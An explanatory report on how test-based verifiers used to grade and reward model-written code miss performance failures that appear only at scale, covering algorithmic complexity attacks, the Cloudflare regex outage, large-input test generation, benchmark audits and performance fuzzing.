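# Can automated verifiers catch failures that only appear at scale?

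## What scale-dependent failures are and how code is checked

A scale-dependent failure is excessive use of time, memory or another resource that doesn't show up on small inputs, with few users or in short runs. A program with such a flaw can return the right answer on every example its author tries, then stall on a list of a hundred thousand items or run out of memory after a week of ordinary use. Security engineers care about these flaws because anyone who controls a program's input may be able to take a service offline. A newer concern is that language models are taught to write code by running their code on tests and rewarding whatever passes, so training doesn't penalize flaws that the tests never trigger.

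### How a test-based verifier works

A verifier is an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a program. The usual kind runs the program on a set of test inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and stops any run that exceeds a time or memory limit. The program passes if every output matches and no run exceeds a limit. For a sorting task, one test might pair the input 3, 1, 4, 2 with the expected output 1, 2, 3, 4. A program that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 within the limits passes that test whichever sorting method it uses.

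Programming contests work this way, and researchers have borrowed the design to grade models. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents spend their effort on contest problems, describes a packing puzzle with a 2.0-second time limit, a 256-megabyte memory limit and 70 test cases. Judges of this kind normally report how a program failed. *Solvita* (2026), a system that trains one component to find inputs that break candidate programs, uses typical verdicts of wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded and runtime error. The time and memory verdicts allow a test-based verifier to report a scale-dependent failure, provided that some test triggers it.

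Time and memory limits are often too loose to catch many of these failures. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service for running model-written code in isolated containers. Each container had two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and tests had 1,800 seconds to finish. That half-hour limit stops a program that hangs, but it would not catch a change that made a ten-second test suite take ten minutes.

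### From verdict to code reward

In reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number, and training makes the attempts with higher numbers more likely. For code, the number can come straight from the verifier. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write the standard version for a program C and a test suite T of inputs I and expected outputs O:

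R(C, T) = 1 if Exec(C, I) = O for every pair (I, O) in T, and 0 otherwise.

Exec(C, I) is the output of C on input I. Xu and colleagues add that the reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. The formula does not include run time, but the code that runs the tests imposes a time limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a minimal version of this code with a default timeout of three seconds, which returns 0 if the tests take longer than that and 1 if they all pass. Run time therefore affects the reward only through whether the tests exceed the limit.

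Training uses that bit as a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had their models write 16 programs per problem. One of their training rules, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that program. Suppose that eight of the 16 programs are wrong, four are right and fast, and four are right but would take hours on a large input, and that every test uses a small input. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every wrong program gets an advantage of −1 and every passing one gets +1, including the slow ones. If instead all 16 are right and half of them are slow, every advantage is zero and the model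 learns nothing from the problem. More training does not help the model tell fast programs from slow ones, because both get the same reward.

Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed, but noted that this partial credit can reinforce brute-force programs. If two of twenty tests use large inputs, a program that fails both but passes the rest still earns a reward of 0.9.

Developers have known for some time that training a model against too few tests gives it an unreliable reward. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) graded programs +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for failing to compile, with no separate grade for slowness. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) used a second trained model to supply the reward, on the grounds that the raw pass-or-fail signal was too noisy because some problems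 had few tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the same company, returned to running answers to contest problems against predefined test cases. All-or-nothing scoring is now common enough that *FrontierSmith* (2026) treats it as the standard set-up for competitive programming. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) extends the idea to agents that edit whole software projects, with rewards computed from compilation results and unit tests.

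The number of attempts made during training also gives developers a reason to keep tests short, since they pay for the computing time. Reflection, the company that released the open-weight model Beam, generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 41 attempts a second. Not all of them were code, but if they had been, each extra second of testing per attempt would have kept about 41 more containers running at all times.

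### How cost grows with input size

Computer scientists group programs by how quickly the number of steps they take grows with n, the size of the input, such as the length of a list. For example, O(n²) means that the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large enough. Adding up a list takes a fixed amount of work per item, so it is linear. Good sorting methods take about n log n steps. A program that compares every item with every other item takes about n² steps (quadratic), and one that tries every possible subset of the items takes about 2ⁿ (exponential).

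| Growth | n = 4 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 4 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| n log₂ n | 8 | about 10,000 | about 1.7 million |
| Quadratic, n² | 16 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Exponential, 2ⁿ | 16 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰,¹⁰³ |

On a list of four items, the quadratic and the exponential program both take 16 steps. On a machine that performs 100 million steps a second, that is 0.16 microseconds, far less than the time needed to start the program, and timing noise would hide any difference between the programs. At n = 1,000, the exponential program will never finish, but the quadratic one takes a hundredth of a second and passes. At n = 100,000, the quadratic program takes 100 seconds and the n log n program about 0.017. With a two-second limit on this machine, a test needs more than about 14,000 items to reject a quadratic program.

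O-notation leaves out constant factors, which can make a program with a worse growth rate faster on small inputs. A linear program that takes 50n steps on a list of n items is slower than a quadratic one that takes n² steps when n is below 50. A verifier that timed both only on short lists would rank the quadratic program first, even though it is slower on every list longer than 50 items.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model on contest problems, rewarding each copy only on tests below a chosen input length, from 100 characters upwards. The lower the limit, the more often the resulting model's programs ran out of time or memory on a full test suite. The researchers also compared two collections of training tests. On hard problems, 28.9% of outcomes were time or memory failures for the model trained on the larger collection,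 against 15.8% for the model trained on fewer tests with a much wider range of input sizes. So adding many more small tests does little to help a verifier catch these failures.

### Size, shape, accumulation and number of machines

A large input is often not enough on its own to cause a failure. The standard illustration, which Crosby and Wallach (2003) use in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, is a plain binary tree, which keeps items in order by placing smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. To add an item, a program starts at the top and walks down until it finds a free place. If 100,000 items arrive in random order, the tree spreads into many branches and the program makes roughly two million comparisons to build it. If they arrive already sorted, each new item goes to the right of the previous one and the tree becomes a single chain. The program then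 has to compare item number i with all i − 1 earlier items, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or about five billion here. With four items, the sorted order takes six comparisons and the best order takes four.

The worst-case cost at size n is the cost of the most expensive input of that size. The average cost is the mean over all inputs of that size, weighted by how likely each one is, so it depends on an assumption about where the inputs come from. For the plain tree, the average is O(n log n) and the worst case is O(n²). A large random test measures something close to the average and provides very little information about the worst case.

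Other failures depend on accumulated use or simultaneous users rather than on a single large or odd input. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration. Its entry *CWE-400*, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, covers products that fail to control the allocation and maintenance of a limited resource. One example is an anti-virus product that left a file open each time it encountered a malformed one. A single leak does no visible harm, but the open files accumulate until the system cannot open another and the scans fail. Another example starts a new process for every incoming connection without counting them. It works with one user, but enough simultaneous users exhaust the machine's processes or memory. A test that starts the program, gives it one input and shuts it down creates neither condition.

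### Complexity attacks

Textbooks had long listed the worst cases of common data structures. Crosby and Wallach showed that an outsider could trigger them deliberately over a network with very little traffic. Their main target was the hash table, which stores each item in one of many buckets. A hash function picks the bucket by doing arithmetic on the item's bytes. Items that land in the same bucket form a list, which the program has to read through to check whether a new item is already there. Inserting n items takes O(n) time if they spread out evenly and O(n²) if they all land in the same bucket.

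The chance that n random items all land in the same one of b buckets is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹. For ten items and 1,000 buckets, that is one in 10²⁷, so no realistic amount of random testing will find this case. But the hash functions of the time were fixed and public, so an attacker could work out colliding items beforehand.

Crosby and Wallach tried worst-case inputs on two versions of the programming language Perl that used different hash functions. Inserting about 90,000 short strings prepared for the older version took that version 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, but took the newer version less than two seconds. Strings prepared for the newer version slowed that version but not the older one. Worst-case inputs depend on the program, so a test suite of hard inputs designed around one solution may be harmless to another solution of the same task.

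Crosby and Wallach's most striking target was Bro, a system that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Bro normally processed about 1,200 packets a second of the kind they sent, but only 24 under attack. With traffic at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem carries, it dropped as much as 71% of the packets it was supposed to inspect. The delays grew over minutes because each time Bro fell behind, lost packets and caught up, it began the next cycle with a longer list in the affected bucket. A test with only a few hundred packets would not have revealed the problem. Bro also accumulated data in memory, about 500 bytes for each packet even when the packets were random, and they calculated that at full speed a machine with 4 gigabytes would run out within two hours.

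Some flaws never became failures. The Apache web server joined repeated fields in a request by a quadratic method, but it accepted at most 100 fields by default, and 100² steps are too few for anyone to notice. A checker that flagged this method as dangerous would have been wrong, even though the method was quadratic. The web cache Squid slowed down only from 10.55 minutes to 14.57 on about 143,000 requests.

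As a remedy, Crosby and Wallach proposed universal hashing, an idea from 1979 that programmers had mostly ignored. When the program starts, it picks its hash function at random from a family in which, for any two different items, the chance that the chosen function makes them collide is below some small number ε. A new item therefore collides, on average, with fewer than nε of the n items already stored. With 100,000 items and an ε of one in 100,000, that is less than one, whatever the items are, provided the attacker does not know which function the program picked. Universal hashing was only moderately slower, though speed was the common objection to it. In a test with 6 megabytes of data, one universal hash function processed 33 megabytes a second, against 50 for about the crudest function anyone would use. Trees have an even older remedy in self-balancing varieties such as red-black trees,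 which guarantee a limit on the time each operation takes, whatever the input.

### Weakness categories and an outage

MITRE's catalogue entry for complexity attacks is *CWE-407*, Inefficient Algorithmic Complexity. It covers algorithms with a slow worst case that an attacker can trigger, gives "quadratic complexity" as another name, and cites Crosby and Wallach. CWE-407 falls under CWE-400 in the hierarchy, and *CWE-1333* falls under CWE-407. CWE-1333 covers slow regular expressions, which are patterns for searching and checking text. Many regular-expression engines use backtracking: when an attempt to match fails, the engine goes back and tries another way of dividing the text among the parts of the pattern. MITRE lists three conditions for this to become a weakness: the number of attempts has to grow exponentially with the length of the input, the input has to be able to fail to match,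 and "the input can be long enough".

In the public vulnerability database GCVE, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing links 916 vulnerabilities to slow regular expressions, and the *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* listing links 6,538 to CWE-400. The larger figure may overstate the number of scale-dependent failures. MITRE discourages using CWE-400 to label real vulnerabilities, and one entry from September 2026 describes a failure unrelated to scale, in which a single malformed value in a WordPress plugin breaks every administration page.

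MITRE rates automated static analysis, which examines code without running it, as highly effective at finding slow regular expressions. For resource exhaustion in general, it calls static analysis "limited" and fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, "opportunistic". These ratings seem about right, because a regular expression is small and has precise rules, so an analyser can examine all of it, whereas a resource leak may depend on code spread across an entire system.

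One slow regular expression took down much of Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes the failure from inside the company. An engineer had written a new firewall rule, containing the expression, to detect a type of web attack. The rule passed the automated tests that ran at 13:37, a large collection of unit tests followed by a huge set of web requests. At 13:42 the company's systems began sending it to every server in the network, which took seconds. Processor use rose to nearly 100% across the network, Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic, and the service was down for 27 minutes. Engineers at first suspected an attack, but ordinary traffic had triggered the failure.

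The tests checked whether the rule blocked what it should and let the rest through, but they did not check for excessive processor use. The test suite's logged running time did not increase either, so timing the tests would have given no warning. Most likely the test requests were too short, or the wrong shape, for the extra work to cause a measurable delay.

The troublesome part of the pattern amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Graham-Cumming counted the steps the engine took on strings made of an x, an equals sign and then more x's. It took 23 steps with one x after the sign, 33 with two, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts exactly fit k² + 7k + 15, where k is the number of x's after the sign. This growth is quadratic, which is milder than the exponential growth in MITRE's list of conditions, and it is hard to notice on short strings.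 If the formula holds, a thousand x's take about a million steps. Repeated across the requests reaching a global network, that work would use up all the available processor time.

Cloudflare's repairs addressed different conditions. It restored a protection against excessive processor use that someone had removed by mistake weeks earlier, and it planned to add performance profiling to the test suite. It decided to release routine rule changes in stages, starting with a few locations, so that a bad rule would first run on real traffic on only a small number of machines. It also set out to replace the regular-expression engine with one that guarantees its run time, using an approach that Ken Thompson published in 1968 and that takes time proportional to the length of the text. Profiling depends on someone supplying an input that exposes the problem, and staged release needs live traffic, while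 the new engine removes the backtracking for every input, including those nobody has thought of. A verifier that grades code before release has no live traffic, so the failures it can catch depend on which of the conditions (size, shape, accumulated use, number of machines or users) it can create or reason about itself.

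## Large inputs in the test suites that grade code

Researchers who examine the test suites that grade model-written code keep finding tasks whose longest input has only five, six or ten items, even though size looks like the easiest of these conditions to create. Contest organisers write large tests but keep most of them private, so people who assemble training sets usually have language models write substitutes.

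### Why model-written tests are small

A model that writes both the input and the expected output of a test has to work out the output without running any code, and the longer the input, the more likely it is to make a mistake. A single wrong digit makes the test reject correct programs, so developers filter the tests. AceCoder, a method for producing tests in bulk, prompts a model for 20 complete tests per problem and then discards every test that a stronger model's solution fails. This filtering removes a larger share of long tests because they contain more mistakes.

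*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a contest problem about a cafeteria to show how tests without large inputs can miss a slow program. The task is to find the most expensive combination of a main dish and a side dish when certain pairs are not available. The rules allow up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, but AceCoder's method produced 16 tests with no more than five of either. A program that tries every pair passed all 16, checking at most 25 combinations on each. On the largest input allowed, it would have to check ten billion, which would take 100 seconds at 100 million steps a second.

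Length is an obstacle even when the model doesn't have to supply the output. HardTestGen, He and colleagues' method, caps the inputs that a model writes out directly at 300 characters, which is room for at most 150 one-digit numbers separated by spaces. It takes about 14,000 numbers to push a quadratic program past a two-second limit. A model can get around this by writing code that generates the input. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Python expression of about fifty characters that produces a list of a million random numbers, which would take about six million characters to write out.

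### Generators and trusted solutions

The remedy is to have the model write a short program, called a generator, that produces the input. Solutions that people already trust then compute the expected output, so the model never has to solve the problem itself. This suits contest problems, because many come with solutions that the contest site has accepted. He and colleagues collected about 32,500 problems with at least one human-written solution and had OpenAI's GPT-4o prepare four kinds of input:

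- Short inputs that the model writes out directly (LLMGen). There are ten per problem, in the style of the examples in the problem statement, and they mostly check for wrong answers.
- Random inputs over the whole permitted range (RPGen). The model works out the types, ranges and constraints from the statement and writes a function that returns one random input. HardTestGen runs it 20 times.
- Random inputs for each kind of answer (SPGen). If nearly every random input to a yes-or-no problem has the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" will pass. For such problems the model writes one function per answer, which runs ten times, and these inputs take the place of RPGen's.
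- "Hacking" inputs (HackGen). The model first describes several flawed programs, such as a brute-force search, then the situations in which they would fail or run out of time, and then writes a generator for each situation. Each generator runs ten times. The instructions tell the model not to bother if the input would merely be large.

A generator can break the problem's rules, for instance by giving the count as 50,000 and then printing 49,999 numbers. So GPT-4o also writes a validator, a function that checks the types, ranges and relations in an input, and HardTestGen drops every input that fails. The validator may skip a rule that would take too long to check, so some invalid large inputs could remain. Peng and colleagues put similar checks, which they call contracts, inside the reference solution, so that it stops as soon as an input breaks a rule such as "n is greater than 0". Contracts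 can also be wrong, so after five conflicts between a contract and the tests, a language model decides which is wrong. The reference solution ran without failing on about 99% of the tests that Peng and colleagues produced this way, compared with 65% to 95% for three simpler ways of prompting.

HardTestGen then runs up to eight trusted solutions on every input. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs they agree on and uses their shared outputs as the expected outputs. About a quarter of the problems allow more than one right answer, and for those the model also writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent.

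The procedure cost about $0.23 per problem and produced tests for 26,600 problems (82%), averaging 39 each. It failed on 6.6% of the problems because all the supposedly trusted solutions were wrong, on another 5.9% because the agreement filter removed everything, and on 3.7% because there were no valid inputs.

He and colleagues also sketch a version for problems without a trusted solution. A model writes a brute-force program, which is easier to get right than a fast one, and this program computes the expected outputs for ten small inputs. The eleventh test is an input of the maximum size with no expected output, so a program passes it by printing anything before time runs out. This test can check speed alone because the other ten check correctness. On 165 contest problems with 50 programs each, this version wrongly accepted 17.7% of the bad programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder's method.

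### The shape of a large input

For some problems, a large random input is enough to expose a slow program. One contest problem asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A model-written program that multiplied every pair passed the small tests but failed HardTestGen's random ones, because it needs about 20 billion multiplications at the maximum size.

He and colleagues use a tree to explain why this doesn't always work. The task is to add up every node's distance to the root. An efficient program visits each node once and adds the length of the edge above it to the distance already found for its parent. A naive program walks from each node up to the root, edge by edge, so the number of steps it takes is the sum of all the nodes' depths.

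Suppose that a generator adds the nodes one at a time and draws each node's parent at random, with equal chances, from the nodes already there. The second node has depth 1. The third hangs either from a node of depth 0 or from one of depth 1, so its average depth is 1.5. By the same reasoning, node number i has an average depth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(i − 1), and the naive program's average total for n nodes is

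n(Hₙ − 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For 100,000 nodes, Hₙ is about 12.09 and the total is about 1.1 million steps, which take a hundredth of a second. If each node is a child of the one before it, the tree is a chain and the total is n(n − 1)/2, as with the sorted items in Crosby and Wallach's example. The program then takes about 5 billion steps, or 50 seconds. A verifier with a two-second limit would therefore accept the naive program on the first tree and reject it on the chain, although both have 100,000 nodes.

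The figure for the random tree depends on how the generator chooses the tree. If every possible tree on 100,000 numbered nodes is equally likely, the average depth grows with the square root of n instead of log n, and the total is about 40 million steps. The naive program would still finish in under half a second.

Another model-written program in the same paper passed large random tests in this way. In a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights, a player starts anywhere and keeps stepping to the right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the longest possible walk, and the program tried every starting square. With random heights, a walk ends after 1.7 comparisons on average, so the program made only about 170,000 comparisons. GPT-4o had written three hacking generators for this problem, which produced falling, rising and alternating heights. Of the three,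 only the falling heights exposed the flaw. They made every walk continue to the end of the row, for a total of about five billion comparisons, and the program timed out.

### What the larger tests caught

He and colleagues say in their introduction that 46% of the programs that pass the tests of CodeContests, a popular collection of contest problems, are correct but too slow for the human-written tests. They don't show how anyone arrived at that figure, so it carries less weight than their own measurements. For these they took 1,253 problems, had three models write ten programs for each, and compared the verdicts of several test suites with the official ones. They also used human submissions to 800 problems. Precision here means the share of accepted programs that really are correct and fast enough, and recall means the share of such programs that the tests accept. (Studies of tools that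 look for flaws use the same two words about reported flaws.)

| Precision (%), by author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTestGen, short inputs only | With random inputs added | With hacking inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 | 51.6 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 | 61.8 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.7 | 80.9 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
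| Humans | 81.5 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

TACO is another collection of problems, with test inputs that a language model wrote directly. He et al. report that HardTestGen improved on existing tests by an average of about 11 points in precision and 11 in recall. The gain was much larger for weak models and hard problems. On the hardest group of problems, 8% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the short inputs were acceptable, compared with 18% of those that passed TACO's tests and 56% of those that passed the full HardTestGen suite.

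Slow programs account for only part of this. The random inputs also cover rare answers, and the hacking inputs include edge cases unrelated to speed. Among the unacceptable programs, 30.0% of the model-written ones exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human-written ones. That may be why HardTestGen did worse on human programs, where its precision was slightly below TACO's. But TACO's tests rejected 19% of the acceptable human programs, while HardTestGen's rejected 7%.

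To see whether better tests make a better code reward, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTestGen's. They then tested both versions on 105 other problems. Before training, 38.5% of single attempts succeeded. After training, 37.0% succeeded with TACO's tests and 39.4% with HardTestGen's, but these differences are too small to mean much with only 105 problems. The gap was larger for the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with HardTestGen's, a difference of eight problems. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from rejecting slow programs.

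### Choosing the size

HardTestGen takes its maximum input sizes from the problem statement, but everyday programming tasks rarely state one. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, find the size by experiment. They start from 563 short Python tasks and give a model a correct solution to each. The model reasons about which inputs would require the most computation, then writes a generator with an adjustable scale. For a program that checks whether a number is prime, the generator should return large primes, because a large random number usually has a small divisor and the program stops early. Liu and colleagues run each generator at scale 2 and keep doubling the scale until some correct solution needs 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory.

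Doubling the scale each round reaches large sizes quickly. If the scale is the length of a list, a quadratic solution running at 100 million steps a second hits the 20-second limit in the sixteenth round, at 65,536 items. But the doubling stops when the slowest correct solution hits the limit. If one of them takes 2ⁿ steps on a list of n items, that happens at 32 items. A quadratic program takes 1,024 steps on a list that short and a linear one takes 32, so both finish almost instantly.

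Liu and colleagues then kept only the tasks on which correct programs fell into at least four clearly different groups by how much computation they used. 121 tasks met this standard with the inputs they had generated, and these tasks make up a benchmark called EvalPerf. Only 25 tasks met it with the most demanding inputs from EvalPlus, an earlier test suite for the same tasks.

Measurements of run time and memory can also help a language model write better generators. In *TRACE*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) study programs that language models have translated between C++, Java and Python. They have GPT-4o write generators, run the resulting inputs on reference programs in all three languages, and keep only inputs on which the outputs agree. Then they show GPT-4o two of the generators whose inputs used the most time and memory, with the measurements, and ask for generators that produce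 more demanding inputs, for up to five rounds. Run time rose from 0.09 seconds on the original tests to 0.80 on the new ones, and peak memory from 24 to 83 megabytes.

The new tests exposed an inefficient translation of a program that computes greatest common divisors. On the small tests, it took 0.02 seconds, the same as another model's translation. On a pair of ten-digit numbers, it took 11.20 seconds, while the other still took 0.02. The slow translation had moved one operation out of a loop, which removed the shortcut that made the original method fast. The input was only two numbers long, so a generator that varied only input length would have missed the problem.

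An average of 0.80 seconds is well below a typical contest time limit, so many inefficient translations would still pass an ordinary verifier. Gong and colleagues instead compare each translation's running time and memory use with those of other correct translations. They count a translation as inefficient if it takes more than twice as long as the best one or uses much more memory. By that standard, 23.5% of the correct translations were inefficient.

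Peng and colleagues generate 20 stress tests per problem, designed to make inefficient programs slow, and keep the five that take the most processor instructions. To judge the result, they measure how much the computation used by 20 programs for the same problem varies. For single functions written by the model Llama 3.1, the standard deviation was 19% of the average on the original tests and 27% on the stress tests. For complete programs, it rose only from 16% to 18%. If even one of the 20 programs used thousands of times as much computation as each of the others, the figure would be above 400%. Either the programs were nearly all of similar efficiency, or the stress tests rarely triggered the bad cases.

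### Tests that fail before they reach the suite

Many generated tests are unusable. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, tried five ways of generating tests, including HardTestGen's, with a range of models. They ran each test on correct programs to check whether it was valid. With HardTestGen's method, the usable share ranged from 48% for GPT-4o to 72% for Claude 4.

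The filter that removes faulty tests can also remove large, valid tests that would catch slow programs. If one of the correct programs is slow, it times out on a demanding test, and the filter discards the test. Luo and colleagues saw this happen to many complex tests. In response, they used only correct programs with run times in the lowest fifth of the range, eight for each problem. This works only if someone has already written fast solutions.

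Luo and colleagues' main result concerns wrong answers. They recorded each faulty program's results as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every official test it failed. They then selected rows that were linearly independent, so that no row was a combination of the others, and as different from one another as possible. This left 9,347 programs for 877 problems. Without this selection, thousands of programs with the same easy mistake would inflate every score. The best combination of method and model exposed just under 63% of the selected programs. This figure is little evidence of how well the tests catch slow programs, because the researchers had kept only programs with wrong answers. Still, some of these programs ran out of time or crashed on generated tests, though they had only given wrong answers on the official ones. The rate of these failures hardly changed when the researchers reduced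 the load on the machine, so some generated tests were probably harsher than the official tests.

Even when models could read a slow program, they usually failed to find an input that made it exceed the time limit. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models faulty human-written programs from the contest site Codeforces and asked for one input that would break each. The best model overall, Qwen3-32B, broke 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit and 22.3% of those that exceeded the memory limit. No model broke more than 27.7% of the programs that exceeded the time limit. Two experienced contestants broke 93.3% of the programs in a smaller sample covering all types of error.

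Yang and colleagues say they did not set out to test performance flaws systematically. Their task also asks for an input, and a model that has to write the input out in full can't make it very large. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there is evidence that better models write better tests. When He and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet in HardTestGen, precision on the hardest of 500 problems rose from 84% to 93%.

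### An audit of four efficiency benchmarks

A simple way to check a test suite is to run it on two programs, one of which is supposed to be faster. Le, Xu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (July 2026) for 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks that measure the efficiency of model-written Python. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both 30 times on the supplied tests, on an otherwise idle machine, and applied a statistical test with a 5% threshold.

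Only 94 of the supposedly faster programs, or 6.11%, were measurably faster. If none were really faster, a 5% significance threshold would still pass about 77 by chance, but 92 of the 94 differences were large, which chance alone would rarely produce.

To find out what had gone wrong with the other 1,444 tasks, two of the researchers compared the programs by hand in a sample of 308. In 99 of them, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement. Most of these programs only had renamed variables or rearranged conditions, and 15 were identical to the ordinary solution. EffiBench, the largest of the four benchmarks, had taken its faster programs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and fairly weak model. The other 209 programs contained a change that should save time, such as a better algorithm or data structure, but the supplied tests didn't show the improvement.

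One task in the benchmark Enamel is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every triple and takes cubic time, while the faster one takes quadratic time. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which form 20 triples. A list of 1,000 numbers has 166 million triples but only about half a million pairs. In an EffiBench task about text, the longest string in the tests has ten characters.

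Le and colleagues then had language models write stronger tests for 1,345 tasks, leaving out the 99 without a real improvement. One model call wrote the tests, another diagnosed any that failed on the ordinary solution, and a third repaired them. For the EffiBench text task, this process produced strings of a million characters. The last column below gives the results for tests written by GPT-4o.

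| Benchmark | Tasks | Measurably faster on the supplied tests | Tasks with new tests | Measurably faster on the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 882 | 178 |
| Enamel | 164 | 11 | 138 | 82 |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 97 | 38 |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 228 | 44 |
| Total | 1,538 | 94 | 1,345 | 342 |

Tests generated by another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, revealed 323 differences. Le and colleagues also tried the COFFE method on the same tasks, which revealed only 27 differences with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6 with GPT-4o. So although the 99% of COFFE tests that ran without failing were valid, apparently few of them were hard.

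EvalPerf's poor result is puzzling because Liu and colleagues chose its tasks for showing clear differences on inputs scaled up to a 20-second limit. Le and colleagues describe the tests they found there as small, so they may have run the tasks' correctness tests instead of the scaled inputs. If so, the audit underrates EvalPerf.

Even the new tests revealed a difference in fewer than half of the 209 tasks in which the researchers had seen a promising change. The tests by GPT-4o revealed one in 102 tasks and those by DeepSeek-V3.1 in 94. Some of the remaining changes may save too little time to measure. In other cases the tests were at fault. For one task, the model wrote tests for a helper function that didn't exist in the faster program, so the two programs couldn't be compared.

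Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were measurably faster than the ordinary solutions in 150 of the 1,538 tasks when timed on the supplied tests, and in 698 when timed on the stronger tests written by GPT-4o. A code reward that compared run times on the supplied tests would have given the model no credit for most of those improvements.

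## Searching for worst-case inputs with performance fuzzing

Performance fuzzers try thousands or millions of inputs, measure how much work each one takes, and build new inputs from those that take the most. They can therefore find slow cases that nobody thought of beforehand, whereas a generator written by a language model relies on the model's prediction of which inputs will be slow.

### The search loop

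Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues (2017), in *SlowFuzz*, described what they believed to be the first tool that does this for programs of any kind without human guidance. SlowFuzz starts with a collection of one or more sample inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from the collection at random.
2. Change it slightly, for example by altering a byte, adding or removing one, or reordering a few.
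3. Run the program on the new input and count the instructions it executes.
4. Add the new input to the collection if it cost more than the earlier ones. Otherwise discard it.

SlowFuzz also records which changes have raised the count before, and at which positions. About half the time it repeats the most successful one, and otherwise it picks one at random.

Petsios and colleagues illustrate the loop with quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item as the "pivot", dividing the other items into smaller and larger ones, and sorting each part the same way. If the pivot is always the first item, a sorted list is the worst case because all the other items end up on the same side. Suppose the collection contains only the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9, on which the program executes 37 lines of code. A random change turns the 8 into a 1, the count rises to 52, and SlowFuzz keeps the new list. Further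 changes eventually produce a sorted list such as 1, 5, 6, 7, 9. The program's inner loop runs 8 times on the original list, 11 times on the second and 14 times on the sorted one, the maximum for five items.

Instruction counts guide a performance fuzzer better than run times do. On OpenBSD's version of quicksort, SlowFuzz reached a slowdown of 3.3 times when guided by instruction counts, but the slowdown never exceeded 23% when it was guided by run time. An interruption by another program can make an ordinary input look slow, and a fuzzer guided by run time then keeps that input and builds on it.

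### Why code coverage misses repeated work

Most fuzzers look for crashes. AFL, one of the best known, keeps an input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached. This works well for crashes because a faulty line can't cause one until the program runs it. But coverage is a poor guide to slowness, since a loop that runs a million times covers the same code as one that runs ten times. In the quicksort example, the sorted list covers no code that the original list hadn't already covered, so a fuzzer that used only coverage would discard the worst case.

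AFL counts how often the program makes each jump from one block of code to another, but it sorts these counts into eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If an input only raises a count from 130 to 190, the count stays in the same group and AFL discards the input. Petsios and colleagues built SlowFuzz on a similar fuzzer with the same groups, and they list this as a limitation because their tool treats 128 repetitions the same as 100,000.

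### SlowFuzz's uneven results

For the sorting programs, Petsios and colleagues used 64-byte inputs and a million rounds of search, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They measured each slowdown against the fastest input found during the search.

| Program | SlowFuzz | Coverage guidance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 41.6 times | not reported |
| Simple quicksort | 5.1 times | not reported |
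| Apple's quicksort | 3.3 times | under 5% |
| OpenBSD's quicksort | 3.3 times | under 5% in one experiment, 23% in another |
| GNU's quicksort | 26% | under 5% |
| NetBSD's quicksort | 9% | under 5% |
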